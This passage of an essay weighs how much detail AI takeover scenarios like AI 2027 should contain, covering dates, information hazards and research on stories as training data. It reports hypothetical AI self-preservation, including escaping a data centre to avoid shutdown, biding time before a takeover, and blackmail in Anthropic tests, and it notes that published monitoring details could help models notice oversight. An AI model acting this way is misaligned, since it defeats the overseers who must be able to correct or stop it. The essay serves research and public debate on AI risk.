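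Dates are harder to leave out. The team's median forecasts for powerful AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so most readers who know only the title have an earlier date in mind than some of the team did. Harms predicted in his response that the story would look too fast in hindsight. A step-by-step story leaves out the wars, scandals and new laws that usually slow things down, because no single one is likely enough to include.

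A wrong date needn't discredit the rest of a scenario. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a sceptical blog post, reports that other experts criticise the timeline most, but calls this a small criticism. Its author suggests adding 20 years and asks, "Does that make you feel much better?" This is only one reader's reaction, but it is right if the extra years don't make AI any safer. Writers can encourage this reaction by stating which details their conclusion depends on.

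### Help for people who want to do harm

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is about the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed data, such as a weapon's blueprint, is the obvious danger. Bostrom adds that a general idea can be dangerous without any data, and that drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even if the idea is already well known.

By that standard, the first two levels of detail carry little risk, because everyone already knows that pandemics and wars kill people. The sequence of events carries more risk if it describes an attack, since it may suggest a plan. The race ending of *AI 2027* outlines the stages of its attack, but its argument would be just as strong if it named only the type of attack.

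The technical method is the most dangerous level of detail to include and the least useful. A superintelligence would probably use a method nobody has thought of yet, so one that a human writer could describe would be a poor forecast, but it could still work for a human attacker.

A future AI could also learn from published scenarios. Harms thinks a misaligned system like the one in *AI 2027* will have read *AI 2027*. It would learn from the slowdown ending that a committee might decide to shut it down, and Harms expects it to escape its data centre as a precaution. The useful detail for such an AI is how people might catch it, which comes well before the ending. *Alignment Pretraining* makes the related point that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help models work out when someone is watching.

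### Stories as training data

Language models learn from published text, including stories about AI systems that deceive and kill people. If a model learns from these stories that AIs behave this way, it could become more likely to do so itself.

*Alignment Pretraining* is the most direct test so far. It trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then gave them situations with two possible actions, one misaligned but tempting. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The researchers wrote the extra documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

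| Training text | Questions that the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus about 1% on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI does seem to make models somewhat worse, since removing it lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points. But the effect of any one story must be tiny, because roughly seven million generated documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by six points on the questions they covered and not at all on the others.

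Later training complicates the result. After the researchers trained the models to be assistants, the one that had seen extra text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the text only near the end of pretraining, the harm could last. The benefit of text about well-behaved AI survived in any case. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given that text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

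These models had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers also lacked the resources to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

Anthropic has found similar effects in larger models. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the blackmail tests, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in that story to behave. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the models hadn't simply memorised the right answer.

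These experiments give little reason to leave the deaths out of a scenario. The behaviour they measured, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, comes before the AI wins, so cutting only the ending would not remove it. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the helpful documents often showed an AI that considered the misaligned action and decided against it. A writer worried about training data could therefore add a second ending in which the AI has the same opportunity and turns it down.

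Stories could also come true by convincing governments and companies that a race is inevitable. Kokotajlo and his coauthors say they "emphatically" aren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Harms agrees that people shouldn't assume they are helpless, but thinks forecasters should still describe the future they find most likely.

### How much ending each purpose needs

In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance of staying in control in December 2027, about two and a half years before they die. The decisive vote, 6–4 to keep using the misaligned AI, comes shortly before that. Nothing people do between 2028 and 2030 makes any difference, so a government that wanted to prevent this future would find nothing to act on in the part of the scenario after 2027.

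The later years still affect how people interpret the earlier ones. In the story's 2028, safety researchers have become "the butt of jokes" because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. Someone who expects an AI to kill people as soon as it can take over would find that calm reassuring. The endgame shows why an AI might wait while it still depends on people, so its good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of good intentions. That lesson is useful both before and after the point of no return.

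How a takeover might end also affects developers' priorities. If it could end in either extinction or survival, developers might try to give AI systems some regard for human life as a second line of defence, in case their attempts to keep control fail. They would have to do this before a takeover, but they would see a reason to do it only if they had thought about what comes after. For this, they need to know only the possible outcomes, their rough probabilities and the AI's likely motives, not how the AI would kill people.

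Forecasters have the most use for a sequence of events, because they can check dated steps against what happens. The early steps are the ones worth dating, since people can still learn from them. For the ending, forecasters can give a probability for each outcome and class of cause.

A policy exercise also needs a detailed sequence of events, but only up to the loss of control, because participants have no decisions left after that. The organisers could then present several endings with a probability for each. If they played out only one, participants might remember it as the prediction.

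A public warning usually needs only the outcome and the general kind of cause. That is enough to answer "But how?" without giving critics a date or method to attack. If the people giving the warning think some humans might survive, they should say that too.

Fiction can justify the most detail, since readers don't expect a novel to be a forecast. It can also change public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, but they think it worked partly because its audience knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. An AI takeover has no such precedent for audiences to remember. Stories that are easy to tell can also mislead both writers and readers. One of the experts quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praises the vivid scenarios in books about superintelligence, but warns that a risk that is easy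 to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one. A slow loss of influence has no villain or final battle, so writers may tell fewer stories about it than its probability warrants.
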